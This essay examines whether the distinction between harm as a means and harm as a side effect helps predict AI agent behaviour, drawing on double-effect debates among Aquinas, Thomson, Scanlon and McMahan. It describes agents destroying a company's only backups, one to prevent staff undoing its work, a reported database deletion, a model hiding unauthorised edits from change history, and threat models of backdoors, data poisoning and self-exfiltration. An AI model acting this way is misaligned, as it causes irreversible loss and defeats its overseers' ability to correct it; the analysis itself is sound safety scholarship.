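# Means, side effects and AI risk: does the distinction help predict harm or only assign blame?

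## The distinction and the questions it is asked to settle

Ethics and criminal law both distinguish harm that someone causes as a means to a goal from harm that they foresee and accept as a side effect of pursuing it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what this distinction is useful for. The question now also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out a task by acting on a computer step by step, often without anyone approving each step. When an agent does damage, the people who run it usually want to know why it acted that way, but it is less clear what they should do with the answer.

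Suppose two agents each have the task of moving a company's customer records to a new database. Both issue the same command, which erases a storage volume holding the only backups of the old records, so the company loses the same data in either case. Agent A has already moved the records and erases the volume because the backups would let staff undo the change. Agent B is still working and erases the volume because it needs an empty one for the new database, though it knows the backups will be lost.

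A real deletion in April 2026 was technically similar to this case. A coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and a single call to the hosting company's interface could wipe that volume without confirmation. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the deletion as a mistake that resulted from misreading a routine task. If that is right, the PocketOS agent resembles neither A nor B.

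An *end* is a result that an agent acts to achieve and wants for its own sake within the case described. A *means* is something the agent brings about because it helps to reach an end. A *side effect* is a result that the agent foresees but does not bring about as an end or a means, and an *accident* is a result that it does not foresee. Agents A and B have the same end, which is to have the new database in place. The loss of the backups is a means for A and a side effect for B. It would be an accident for an agent that believed the volume was empty, and an end for an agent that wanted the backups gone for no further purpose. An agent's *intention* consists of its ends and means. For an AI system, *intention* here means whatever plays that role in explaining its choice of action, whether or not the system has beliefs or wishes as people do.

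A and B differ in whether the plan depends on the loss. If someone had copied the backups to another site the day before, B's plan would still have worked, but A's would have failed because the staff could have restored the old records. Whether the agent regrets the harm does not affect the distinction. A dentist who probes a tooth and asks where it hurts causes pain as a means, however sorry she is, because she uses the pain to find the problem.

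The distinction is not always easy to draw. Emptying a volume and destroying its contents are the same event on the disk, so someone could argue that B used the destruction of the backups as its means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports no clear resolution of it. B's case is usually read as one in which B needs the space and would delete the files whether they were backups or junk.

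### The two bombers and the doctrine of double effect

The standard example in philosophy is a pair of bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits the pair to Michael Bratman, who drew on earlier cases from Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. The fullest version is in McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009). Both pilots fight in a just war, make the same physical movements and aim at victory. Each bombs a military facility, and the explosion also destroys the children's hospital beside it. The *tactical bomber* wants to destroy the facility for the military advantage and foresees that the children will die. The *terror bomber* wants to kill the children so that the frightened enemy will surrender, and he hits the facility only because that is the best way to produce an explosion large enough to destroy the hospital. Agent A corresponds to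 the terror bomber and Agent B to the tactical bomber.

Many people judge that the tactical bomber may drop his bombs and the terror bomber may not, even when both are equally certain to kill the same number of children. The doctrine of double effect is the traditional account of that judgment. It holds that a harm we may not cause as an end or a means is sometimes permissible as a proportionate side effect.

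The doctrine goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and a question about self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death is not part of that intention. The defence is lawful as long as he uses no more force than he needs.

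Scholars disagree about how much of the later doctrine is already in that passage. In *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, the Jesuit theologian Mangan (1949) disputed a 1937 dissertation by Vicente Alonso, who had concluded that Aquinas ruled out killing an attacker as an end but allowed it as a means, and so did not hold the doctrine at all. Mangan answered that Aquinas elsewhere counts intermediate goals among the things a person intends, and that in the same article he describes officials who "intend" a death for the sake of the common good, which is to intend it as a means. An older edition of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the doubters on one narrow point, that Aquinas never says it is forbidden to intend the death as a means to self-defence.

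The modern doctrine is clearer than its source. In Mangan's formulation a person may perform an act that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

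Erasing a volume is an ordinary operation, so both agents satisfy the first condition. Agent A fails the second and third. Agent B satisfies those two but has difficulty meeting the fourth, because finishing a database move on time is a weak reason for destroying a company's only backups. B's action is even harder to justify if it could have asked for another volume. The version of the conditions in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires agents to get the good effect without the bad one if they can. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that agents must also accept some extra risk or burden themselves to keep the side effect small.

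So the doctrine does not permit every harmful side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who foresees but does not intend a patient's death. The lack of intent may help justify giving strong pain relief to someone who is dying, but it could never justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones. Some defenders hold a weaker version of the doctrine, in which causing harm as a means is not always forbidden but needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect of pursuing the same end.

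### Permissibility, blame and prediction

People who ask whether A is worse than B may be asking any of three things.

They may be asking about permissibility, or whether the agent may act as it does. Double effect is a doctrine about this question, which a pilot faces before takeoff and a company faces when it writes rules for its agents. Writing in 2009, McMahan recalls that moral philosophers broadly agreed until about forty years earlier that intention bears on permissibility. He thought that the doctrine had probably since become a minority position. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon are among those who deny that intention determines permissibility.

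They may instead be asking about blame, which is a response, such as resentment or withdrawn trust, to what an agent's reasons show about the agent. Or they may want a prediction. Scanlon uses the term *predictive significance* for what we can infer from an intention about the likely consequences of an act and about what the agent will do later.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A corroded valve that has leaked once will probably leak again, but nobody resents it. A clerk who steals from the till on the day the shop closes for good deserves blame, even though he cannot steal from the shop again. An engineer who wipes a disk because a colleague wrongly assured her that it was empty has done something she should not have done, but few people would blame her or expect her to do it again. Calling a harm a side effect does not settle any of the questions either.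 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling civilian deaths a side effect of an air raid does not by itself show that the raid was permissible or that the commanders bear no responsibility for the deaths.

In practice, people's answers to these questions bias one another. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. A reader who is already angry about the lost backups may therefore call the loss a means when a calmer reader would call it a side effect, and then cite that classification to justify the anger.

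### Misalignment, power-seeking and two senses of "reckless"

Writers on AI safety have their own vocabulary for harmful agents, and it cuts across the terms above.

*Misalignment* is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users want, other than through honest mistakes. The definition covers both agents. It would not cover an agent that erased the volume in the sincere and reasonable belief that it was empty. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the dangers of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, includes in the threat it studies misaligned actions that raise the risk of later harm, whether the model intends the added risk or produces it as a side effect.

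Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 counts misalignment as harm-inducing whether or not the harm is intended. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the definitions but objected that the main threat model still centres on AI systems that do damage on purpose, and gives too little room to systems that do it incidentally while pursuing something else. The listed scenarios lend the objection some weight. They include planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of future models and a model's copying itself out of the company's control, and an agent seems unlikely to do most of these as a by-product.

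*Power-seeking* means gaining resources, access or influence because they help with many goals. Anthropic treats it as an instrumental goal, and had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview check the company's training tasks for any in which gathering resources or influence would help a model to score well. Since power-seeking is itself a means, it is easy to confuse with causing harm as a means. But the means in question is the power, and the harm may stand in either relation to it. All four combinations are possible:

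- Agent A destroys the backups as a means and seeks no power. It protects one change and gains nothing that would serve it in another task.
- Agent B destroys them as a side effect and seeks no power.
- An agent that takes over idle servers because spare computing capacity is useful for almost anything, knowing that another team's overnight jobs will fail, seeks power and causes harm as a side effect.
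- An agent that locks out the administrators so that it can keep wide permissions for whatever comes next seeks power and causes harm as a means.

A takes away the staff's ability to reverse a decision, but on the definition used here that would count as gaining power only if A wanted such control for its general usefulness. In the case as described, A wants one database left alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar example from a real agent, in which an early version of the model edited files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic was fairly confident that behaviour of this sort served the assigned task and not a hidden goal.

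Anthropic calls much of this behaviour "reckless", a word with an older and stricter meaning in law. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for American criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind towards a harmful result, listed here from most to least serious. A person acts *purposely* if causing the result is his conscious object, *knowingly* if he is aware that the result is practically certain, *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. By analogy, Agent A acts purposely, and Agent B acts knowingly because it is certain that the backups will be lost. An agent would be legally reckless if it suspected that the volume might contain backups and erased it without checking. Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of a more serious state of mind also satisfies a requirement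 for a less serious one, so B's knowledge would be enough to establish recklessness.

The *System Card*, by contrast, calls a model reckless when it appears to ignore common-sense or stated safety limits on its actions. Anthropic adds that it uses the word loosely and does not generally mean it to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. In a later assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems, Anthropic described recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. This is closer to a claim about the model's motives, but it still does not distinguish means from side effects. A and B are both reckless in Anthropic's sense, because both ignore the obvious limit against destroying a company's only backups and do so for the sake of the task.

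### Where the dispute turns

How much this matters for AI risk depends on three points. One is whether anyone can tell Agent A from Agent B. Their commands are identical, and an agent's own account of its reasons may mislead. Anthropic conceded in the same assessment that it had initially made claims about its models' beliefs that were too strong because they relied on the models' own statements.

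Another question is whether the difference predicts *escalation*, meaning later harm that is more severe, more persistent or better concealed than the earlier harm. Agent A has acted to stop people from correcting its work, and it may do so again by other routes. Agent B has shown that it will destroy something valuable when that is convenient, which is also a reason for concern. Which agent is more likely to do worse next is an empirical question.

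The distinction could also affect which safeguard the company should choose, but only if some safeguard worked better against one agent than the other. If the company keeps its backups where no agent has permission to delete them, neither A nor B can erase them, and nobody needs to know which agent is which.

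## Thomson and Scanlon: why intention does not decide permissibility

The American moral philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon agree with defenders of double effect that the tactical bomber and the terror bomber have different intentions, but they deny that this settles which of them may drop his bombs. They argue that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, which come mainly from its effects and the available alternatives. They think intention matters when we judge the person who acts.

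### The pilot's question

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) asks when people may kill to save their own lives. She thinks nobody may kill a bystander for that purpose, and she discusses the tactical bomber because he looks like an exception. In her version, a pilot has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may. A believer in double effect would apparently have to reply that he may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the factory and merely foreseeing the children's deaths, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson calls this reply a "queer performance" and doubts that anyone really thinks the pilot should decide by "looking inward" for the intention he would have.

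Thomson adds the case of Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her, because she needs it to live. Alfred would be gravely at fault for acting with that intention, but being at fault is different from acting impermissibly. Someone can also act impermissibly without being at fault, through an innocent mistake. Thomson concludes that neither fault nor intention bears on permissibility. She notes that defenders could reinterpret double effect as a doctrine about fault, but it would then no longer be a doctrine about what people may do.

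McMahan finds the Alfred case less clear than it looks, because Alfred has a false belief. Most philosophers recognise several senses of "permissible", which depend on the facts, the agent's evidence or the agent's beliefs. Giving his wife the medicine is permissible given the facts, but not given Alfred's belief that it is poison.

McMahan also answers the pilot's question. People who want to act permissibly do not usually consult their intentions, since they will not have settled on one until they know what they may do. But the terror bomber already has his reason for dropping the bombs, and he might ask whether he may drop them for that reason. Thomson can agree that terrorising the enemy does not justify killing children. McMahan concludes that it would be impermissible for the bomber to act on that intention.

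Thomson could reply that this answers a different question, because if destroying the factory is important enough to justify the raid, it justifies the raid whether or not the pilot cares about the factory. She and McMahan disagree partly about what counts as an option. McMahan treats dropping the bombs in order to kill the children as something the pilot can choose or avoid, separately from dropping the bombs. For Thomson, the pilot decides only whether to drop them.

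Thomson returned to the subject in a 1999 article on physician-assisted suicide, which Cavanaugh (2016) quotes at length in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*. A dying patient desperately wants an injection that will end his pain but also kill him. The only available doctor would give it out of revenge, intending his death. Under double effect she may not proceed, so the patient must go on suffering. Thomson thinks this cannot be right. In her view, the doctor's reason shows something bad about the doctor but does not affect whether she may give the drug. Scanlon retells the case with a doctor who dislikes her patient and relishes the thought of his death. He adds that the patient should not have to wait until a doctor with better intentions comes on duty.

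Cavanaugh replies that the vengeful doctor has put herself in a moral dilemma, because she no longer has the aim of relieving pain that her profession requires. That may be a fair criticism of her, but it does not explain why the patient should be left in pain. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, gives a stronger reply. A prosecutor who found proof that the doctor's only motive was revenge would be right to charge her with murder, and prosecutors charge people for wrong acts, not for defective characters. A hospital official who knew of the motive should also replace her if a compassionate doctor could take over. Yet Holton allows that the official should perhaps let the vengeful doctor go ahead if the patient could get relief no other way, which concedes much of Thomson's point.

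### Scanlon's hospital cases

Scanlon published his version of the argument in 2000 as his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He begins with the cases that make double effect most attractive.

In *Drug Shortage*, six patients have the same fatal disease. The one in Room A is so ill that he would need the entire supply of medicine, which is enough to cure the five in Room B. Everyone agrees that the hospital may treat the five. In *Transplant*, five patients need organs, and a doctor could get them by giving a lethal injection to a man in Room A who has come for a check-up. Everyone agrees that the doctor may not do this. A natural explanation is that the doctor would be killing the man, whereas the hospital in *Drug Shortage* would only be letting someone die.

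*Drug/Transplant* is a problem for that explanation. The five in Room B need organs, and the man in Room A needs the medicine. If the staff withhold it, he will soon die with his organs undamaged. They would be treating him exactly as they treat the patient in *Drug Shortage*, but everyone Scanlon discussed the case with thought it impermissible to withhold the medicine. The obvious remaining difference is that the patient's death is a side effect in *Drug Shortage* and a means in *Drug/Transplant*.

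These reactions may depend on what hospitals owe their patients, so Scanlon also considers a version of the case outside a hospital. A driver hears over the radio that a car taking medicine to a dying man has stalled nearby. The driver could easily restart it, but knows that five people will get transplants if the man dies soon. Here too, it seems impermissible for the driver to leave the car stalled.

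Scanlon found the appeal to intention immediately attractive, but as far as he knew, nobody had satisfactorily explained why it should matter whether someone intends a harm or only foresees it. He also thought the distinction gives the wrong answer in Thomson's *Loop* case. In the ordinary case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think she may. In *Loop*, the side track rejoins the main line, so the trolley would reach the five from the other direction if hitting the one person did not stop it. The bystander now needs the collision to save the five, which makes it a means. Thomson and Scanlon think she may still throw the switch, and Thomson doubts that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference.

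McMahan has never shared this intuition. He supposes that the bystander, after throwing the switch, finds she has time to free the man on the side track. In the ordinary case she would clearly have to free him, but in *Loop* she needs his body to stop the trolley. Refusing to free him then seems to McMahan no better than pushing a man into the trolley's path, which most people think is wrong. The philosopher Frances Kamm questions whether someone who acts only because a result will follow must intend that result. Because there is so much disagreement about *Loop*, it is weak evidence for either side.

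Scanlon's other example does not involve trolleys. Thomson suggested an earlier form of it to him. An air commander describes to the prime minister a planned raid that would destroy a munitions plant and kill a number of civilians, whose deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. The commander asks whether the raid is permissible. The prime minister would not reply that it depends on whether the commander would be intending the civilian deaths or merely foreseeing them as a useful side effect. Scanlon repeated the example in his book *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he says explicitly that he is holding fixed both the consequences of the raid and what everyone has reason to believe about them. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) quotes the passage.

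A defender of the doctrine can answer that approving a raid and flying it are different acts. McMahan imagines a commander with two pilots. One would bomb a military facility for the right reason, but he is incompetent and would probably be shot down or miss. The other is highly skilled but would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital next door and spread terror. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot would act impermissibly, because commanders are responsible for what their subordinates do, not for why they do it. This reply protects the doctrine but makes it less useful to the person in charge. If McMahan is right, a commander has little reason to stop a pilot whose act would be impermissible only because of his intention.

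### Using a principle to decide and using it to criticise

If intention does not explain why *Drug/Transplant* is wrong, Scanlon needs to say why intention seems to explain it. Thomson thought people confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether doing it shows that the person is bad. Scanlon thinks this is partly right, but he cites Jonathan Bennett, who pointed out that it is unclear whether people who use a harm as a means are any worse than people who accept the same harm as a side effect. Thomson's vengeful doctor seems bad because her end is revenge.

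Scanlon therefore draws a different distinction, between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it afterwards to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise in order to make money. Looking back, we can rightly criticise him for treating the money as a sufficient reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he should not take the more profitable course, the answer would have been that he had promised, not that he would be aiming at his own benefit. The promise makes the act wrong, and the selfish reason is a fault in how he decided.

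Scanlon applies the same analysis to the bombers. The ordinary prohibition on deadly force has an exception for war. It covers attacks on military objectives, such as munitions plants, provided that the attackers take care to limit civilian casualties and that the casualties they expect are proportionate. Civilians are not a military objective, even if killing them would end the war sooner. Terror bombing therefore lacks the justification that the exception requires, whatever the pilots or their commanders intend, and is impermissible. A raid that hits a munitions plant and also kills enough people to demoralise the country is permissible only if it would be permissible even without the demoralising effect. Scanlon thinks people rightly notice that the terror bomber reasons badly in counting demoralisation as a justification, but then mistake the bad reasoning for what makes the raid wrong.

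*Drug/Transplant* has a similar structure. Hospital staff have a strong reason to give a dying man the medicine he needs. Other patients' need for the same medicine can justify an exception, but their need for his organs cannot. Scanlon bases this on contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If other people's need for our organs could justify letting us die, our bodies would be resources on which everyone had the same initial claim. Scanlon assumes that nobody could reasonably reject the idea that people have special authority over their own bodies, though he admits he has no full defence of this.

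Scanlon's account depends on choosing the right exceptions, and his critics focus on the one for war. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, objects to Scanlon's claim that killing civilians does not produce a "military advantage" even when it shortens the war by breaking public morale. People bomb cities because they expect a military benefit. Scanlon could define a military advantage as one that armies are permitted to pursue, but he would then be assuming what he is trying to explain.

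McMahan makes a related objection with a third bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums on its unjust war and will surrender if support falls below a certain level. The bomber kills enough of the war's civilian supporters to push support below that level, without terrorising anyone. McMahan argues that military advantage has no value in itself and can justify killing only because it leads to a just victory. If killing civilians is permissible when it accompanies a neutral step towards victory, it should also be permissible when it leads to victory directly. But most people would think this bomber may not act.

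Scanlon might answer that this bomber's victory comes about through the deaths, while the tactical bomber's does not. McMahan and Thomson both doubt that causal order could matter so much once we set intention aside. Suppose a pilot bombs the factory and the hospital together, and the enemy surrenders out of terror rather than for lack of munitions. Thomson does not think this would show that dropping the bombs was wrong.

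Thomson offers no alternative account of what is wrong with terror bombing. She suggests that it may be wrong only because it is mostly, or perhaps always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war, which implies that it could be permissible where it was necessary. McMahan considers this a serious problem because few moral beliefs are as firm as the belief that terrorism differs from just war. He sees no reason to replace a simple explanation of that belief with separate exceptions, although he concedes that it might not occur to him to make intention relevant if he were designing morality from scratch.

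These objections weaken Scanlon's replacement for double effect more than they weaken the original complaint against it. Someone can agree with Thomson about the pilot's question and still be unsure what makes terror bombing wrong. Wołk, who defends Scanlon, thinks Scanlon's criticism succeeds only against an absolute version of the doctrine, on which aiming at an innocent person's death is always wrong. But the prime minister's case also seems to be a problem for the weaker version, on which harm as a means merely needs a stronger justification. The prime minister would still have to ask about the commander's intentions to find out how strong a justification the raid needed.

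### Whether people can choose their reasons

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon added the argument that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose between, and that nobody can simply choose what to see as a reason. In his example, which Cavanaugh and McMahan both discuss, a woman would be happy to see a man she hates die. She rescues him from danger anyway, because his heir is her political rival and would spend the inheritance on a campaign. We could say that she ought to rescue him for a better reason, but she might be unable to see its force. Since rescuing him is clearly permissible, Scanlon concludes that she is permitted to do it for a bad reason.

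McMahan replies that defenders of double effect do not require people to act for the best reason. They only forbid acting for wrongful reasons, and keeping money from a rival by saving a life is not wrongful. He then describes someone who could save a stranger with trivial sacrifice, but who has nothing else to gain from it and does not see her need as a reason to save her. On Scanlon's view, this person apparently cannot choose to save her, so letting her die could not be impermissible, which is absurd.

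Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, adds that people also arrive at their means by judging what they have reason to do. If nothing that results from such a judgement can be impermissible, then no act that someone takes as a means can be impermissible either. These replies seem strong, but they don't affect the examples of the pilot and the prime minister, because neither depends on whether people can choose their reasons.

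### Whether victims have a complaint

Scanlon said nobody could explain why the difference between intending and foreseeing a harm should matter. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, offers an explanation that focuses on the victim. He argues that people who use others in ways that harm them also offensively presume that their victims are available for their purposes. In McMahan's summary, Quinn thinks our rights protect us more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm.

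Thomson doubts that using people is especially bad. She imagines a track worker in the path of a subway train. In one case, he can save himself by shoving a colleague in front of the train to stop it. In another, he can save himself by forcing his way into an alcove where a colleague is already standing, crushing the colleague to death. He needs the colleague's body only in the first case, but Thomson thinks the two acts are equally bad, because crushing a man as if he were not there shows him no more respect than using him.

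Kamm answers Quinn more directly, in a passage that McMahan quotes. Suppose that the tactical bomber is permitted to drop his bombs, and that the terror bomber would drop the same bombs on the same people. Kamm argues that the terror bomber's bad reason alone does not give his victims a right that he refrain. They cannot object to the act by pointing to anything that affects them.

McMahan tests this with a case he calls the *Altruistic Killer*. An innocent man is about to be murdered. A passer-by could save him only by shooting the murderer, with a gun whose recoil would break several of the passer-by's own bones. The injury is serious enough that it is permissible for him to refuse. He is unusually altruistic and would normally accept it, but he realises that the innocent man's organs could save several other people. Fearing that the murderer will damage the organs, he shoots the innocent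 man in the head, breaking his own bones anyway.

The victim would have died at about the same time anyway, so he cannot show that this killing is worse for him. By Kamm's test he seems to have no complaint, but most people would say that the passer-by may not kill him. Kamm and Thomson both think that killing is often harder to justify than letting someone die. McMahan argues that this difference also concerns the agent's part in the death, not how the victim fares. If a right against being killed can depend on the agent's part in the death, people might also have a stronger right against being killed as a means.

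The case does suggest that Kamm's test is too strict. It gives less support to the view that intention decides permissibility, because killing a man and leaving him to be killed are different acts that a witness could tell apart. The two bombers, by contrast, do the same thing to the same people.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, tries to supply the missing explanation from natural law theory, the tradition in which Aquinas worked. On this theory, choosing something as an end or a means shapes a person's character in a way that merely accepting it as a side effect does not. Anyone who chooses to destroy a basic good such as life sets their will against it. Moschella argues that double effect will seem arbitrary without this background. Her explanation will persuade people who already accept the theory, but Thomson could reply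 that it is again about how an act shapes the agent.

### Acts that include an intention

The bomber cases assume we can keep an act the same while changing the intention behind it. Lillehammer argues that some acts do not allow this. Suppose someone announces in front of your friends that you entered a talent competition and the judges threw you out in disgust. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but the speaker tells it purely to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that the speaker took advantage of your vulnerability, which would be wrong under any intention. Lillehammer thinks no deeper explanation is necessary, since anyone who understands that this was a deliberate humiliation already knows what was wrong with it. Even if you were so used to this person's bullying that the remark left you indifferent, you could still think it impermissible.

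The example supports a role for intention, but the speaker wants the humiliation as an end. Lillehammer observes that the usual bomber cases compare only harm as a means with harm as a side effect. He finds it harder to dismiss the idea that aiming at harm as an end makes an act impermissible, and imagines a bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. Even if he is right about that bomber, it does not follow that the terror bomber and the tactical bomber differ in permissibility.

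Holton argues more broadly that murder, theft, fraud and torture all include an intention, so we cannot remove the intention and still have the same act. He thinks people need such concepts to resist temptation. Under pressure they find reasons why a rule does not apply, as American officials did in 2002 when they defined torture so narrowly that physical pain had to match that of organ failure or death. A prior resolution not to torture can block this kind of reasoning, whereas a resolution against specific techniques would encourage interrogators to invent new ones, and one against causing any pain would rule out some medical care. Holton concludes that people who want to act well must sometimes examine their own resolutions and motives.

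This is a good objection to the claim that moral deliberation should only ever look outward. But Holton recognises that it does not restore double effect. A resolution can help people do what is right without making it right. He also expects intention to matter little to permissibility in cases of euthanasia and war, where familiar concepts such as murder are hard to apply. Thomson and Scanlon rely most on these cases.

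FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, thinks that Thomson's objection misunderstands how intention enters the doctrine. He reformulates double effect using the distinction between a type of act and a token, a particular performance of it, so that an act's permissibility no longer depends on the character of whoever performs it. One way to develop this is to ask whether anyone could perform this type of act, in these circumstances, for a good end and with the harm only as a side effect. An adviser could answer that question without asking about the pilot's state of mind.

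But on this version, if the tactical bomber may bomb the facility, then so may a terror bomber in the same circumstances, and the doctrine no longer distinguishes between them. Its defenders also need to explain why a possible good intention should be enough to permit an act when a possible bad one is not enough to forbid it.

### What the arguments leave open

Scanlon wrote in 2000 that a more general argument would be needed to show that intention never matters, and that it was unclear whether one could succeed. He also described cases in which intention does make a difference. In one, you explain your campaign strategy to a friend who secretly plans to run for the same post. It is wrong for her to let you go on, but on his account this is fundamentally because she lets you continue on a false assumption, not because of her plan. Markoč (2016), in a doctoral dissertation, defends the stronger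 claim that intention is relevant to permissibility only in derivative ways like this one.

Even that stronger claim is about reasons for and against an act, so it does not imply that observers should ignore intentions when predicting what will happen. Scanlon held the expected consequences of the raid fixed, but in practice people often learn what to expect from what someone intends. He accepts this and calls it predictive significance.

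Holton recounts another of Thomson's examples, in which Eisenhower sends American troops to the beaches of occupied France in order to get many of them killed. Thomson thinks that this aim would have been no reason to cancel the invasion, provided that the plan was sound. But a general with that aim would be an unreliable planner, so anyone who discovered it would have had good reason to check the plan.

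The same holds for the agents that erase the backups. Suppose each had first asked the company for permission. The company should have refused both requests, because neither erasure would have brought it anything worth the loss of its only backups. It could have refused without asking what either agent intended, so the two erasures may be equally impermissible. The company would still have good reason to find out why each agent had asked, because the answer might help it predict what that agent would try next.

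## The case that intention predicts what an agent does next

In chapter 2 of *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon accepts that an agent's intention can sometimes affect whether an act is permissible, in some cases through its predictive significance. Lillehammer gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to you in order to harm you. That intention may change the likely results of breaking the promise, and it also gives you reason to worry about what that person will do to you later.

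The claim that intention predicts what an agent does next is consistent with Scanlon's criticism of double effect. On his view, an act's likely consequences are among the reasons that decide whether it is permissible, and an intention can be evidence of those consequences, just as the smell of gas is evidence that striking a match would be dangerous. The danger comes from the gas, and someone who already knew about the leak would learn nothing from the smell.

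Scanlon held the expected consequences of the raid fixed in his example, but a real prime minister could seldom do that. If the air commander let slip that he wanted the civilians dead, she would have to reconsider where he would drop his bombs if cloud hid the munitions plant. She might then refuse permission because she expected more deaths.

In the comments under *intention and impermissibility* (2007), a philosophy blog post, the blogger gives an example that helps show when intention predicts what an agent does next. If a missile is going to destroy its target, the motives of the general who launches it don't affect where it lands. Fighter pilots, however, may have to react to changing circumstances. If they can choose between doing more military damage and killing more civilians, their choice may depend on how they first understood the mission. The blogger concludes that sending pilots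 with the right intentions matters purely because of the results. An AI agent that works step by step is more like the pilots than the missile, because it makes many further choices after it starts.

### Intention as evidence about unfinished acts

Intention is especially informative when an act is only the first step towards a harm. *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Markoč, 2016) discusses Scanlon's case of a man who buys rat poison to kill his wife. Buying rat poison is normally harmless. Scanlon compares this purchase to buying the poison for a neighbour who would use it to kill his own wife. In both cases the buyer knowingly helps bring about a murder, and in the first case his own intention makes the murder probable.

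Markoč then imagines another man, who buys the poison to kill rats but foresees that he will very probably use some of it on his wife. This purchase seems just as impermissible, so Markoč concludes that the first man's intention is not what makes his purchase wrong. He grants, however, that in real life a man who buys poison intending to kill his wife is more likely to do it than a man who merely foresees that he might.

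Markoč also denies that the added risk explains why all such preparations are wrong. Suppose the husband already has another poison at home and would certainly use it if he could not buy this one. Buying the rat poison does not make his wife's death any more likely, but it still seems impermissible. This is a good objection to a theory of wrongness, but it also shows why his intention is a better guide to the danger than the purchase is, since his wife would still have been in danger if a shopkeeper had refused to sell him the rat poison.

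The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes had made a similar argument about criminal attempts in *The Common Law* (1881). He cited a case in which a man lit a match to set fire to a haystack but blew it out when he saw someone watching. The court ruled that this was an attempt. Lighting a match is not usually dangerous. Holmes thought the law looks at intent in such cases because it makes harm likely, not because it shows that the act was wicked. He explained theft the same way. A thief may be caught before the owner has lost anything for good, so the law treats the intent to keep the property as a sign of what would probably have happened.

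Holmes generally wanted the criminal law to judge people by external standards, not by their inner moral state. Like Scanlon, he could still treat intent as evidence. His argument is strongest when the harm depends on choices the person has yet to make. For example, once a burning match has landed in the hay, the thrower's intent does little to predict whether the hay will burn.

Intention also helps predict what an agent will do after it lists every place where a company stores its backups. The agent will probably stop there if it is compiling an inventory, but if it wants to prevent staff from restoring the old records, the list is the start of a plan to delete the backups. After the backups are deleted, knowing the agent's intention can no longer help predict that loss, but it may still help predict what the agent will do about a surviving copy.

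### Planning around an intended harm

To support predictions like these, we need to explain how intending a harm changes later behaviour. Bratman (1987) gives an explanation in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, where he treats intentions as parts of partial plans. People settle on some things in advance and work out the details later, which lets them coordinate their activities over time and with each other.

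In his version of the two bombers, a school stands next to a munitions plant. In the passage Information Philosopher quotes, he says he is mainly interested in the psychology behind the distinction, not the moral principle. He specifies that the strategic bomber (other writers call him the tactical bomber) worried a lot about the children before deciding that destroying the plant was worth the harm to them. The two bombers differ in what they have to do next.

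The terror bomber intends to kill the children, so he has to work out when the school will be full and which bombs would destroy it. The strategic bomber expects the children to die, but he only has to work out how to bomb the plant.

An intention also rules out options that would conflict with it. Bratman imagines the terror bomber considering a troop movement that would be useful in itself but would alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. The bomber has to reject the movement or give up his plan, because the bombing would no longer work with the children gone. The strategic bomber has no such reason, and he might welcome the evacuation.

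Finally, people keep track of what they intend and adjust their behaviour to achieve it. If the terror bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to find that school and bomb it instead. The strategic bomber will carry on to the plant.

Bratman argues that a person can take an expected result into account when choosing and still not intend it. The strategic bomber compared bombing the plant and killing the children with doing neither, and he chose the first. One might object that he therefore seems to intend everything he chose, including the deaths. But although the deaths affected his decision, he does not go on to plan how to cause them, reject options that would prevent them, or follow the children if they move.

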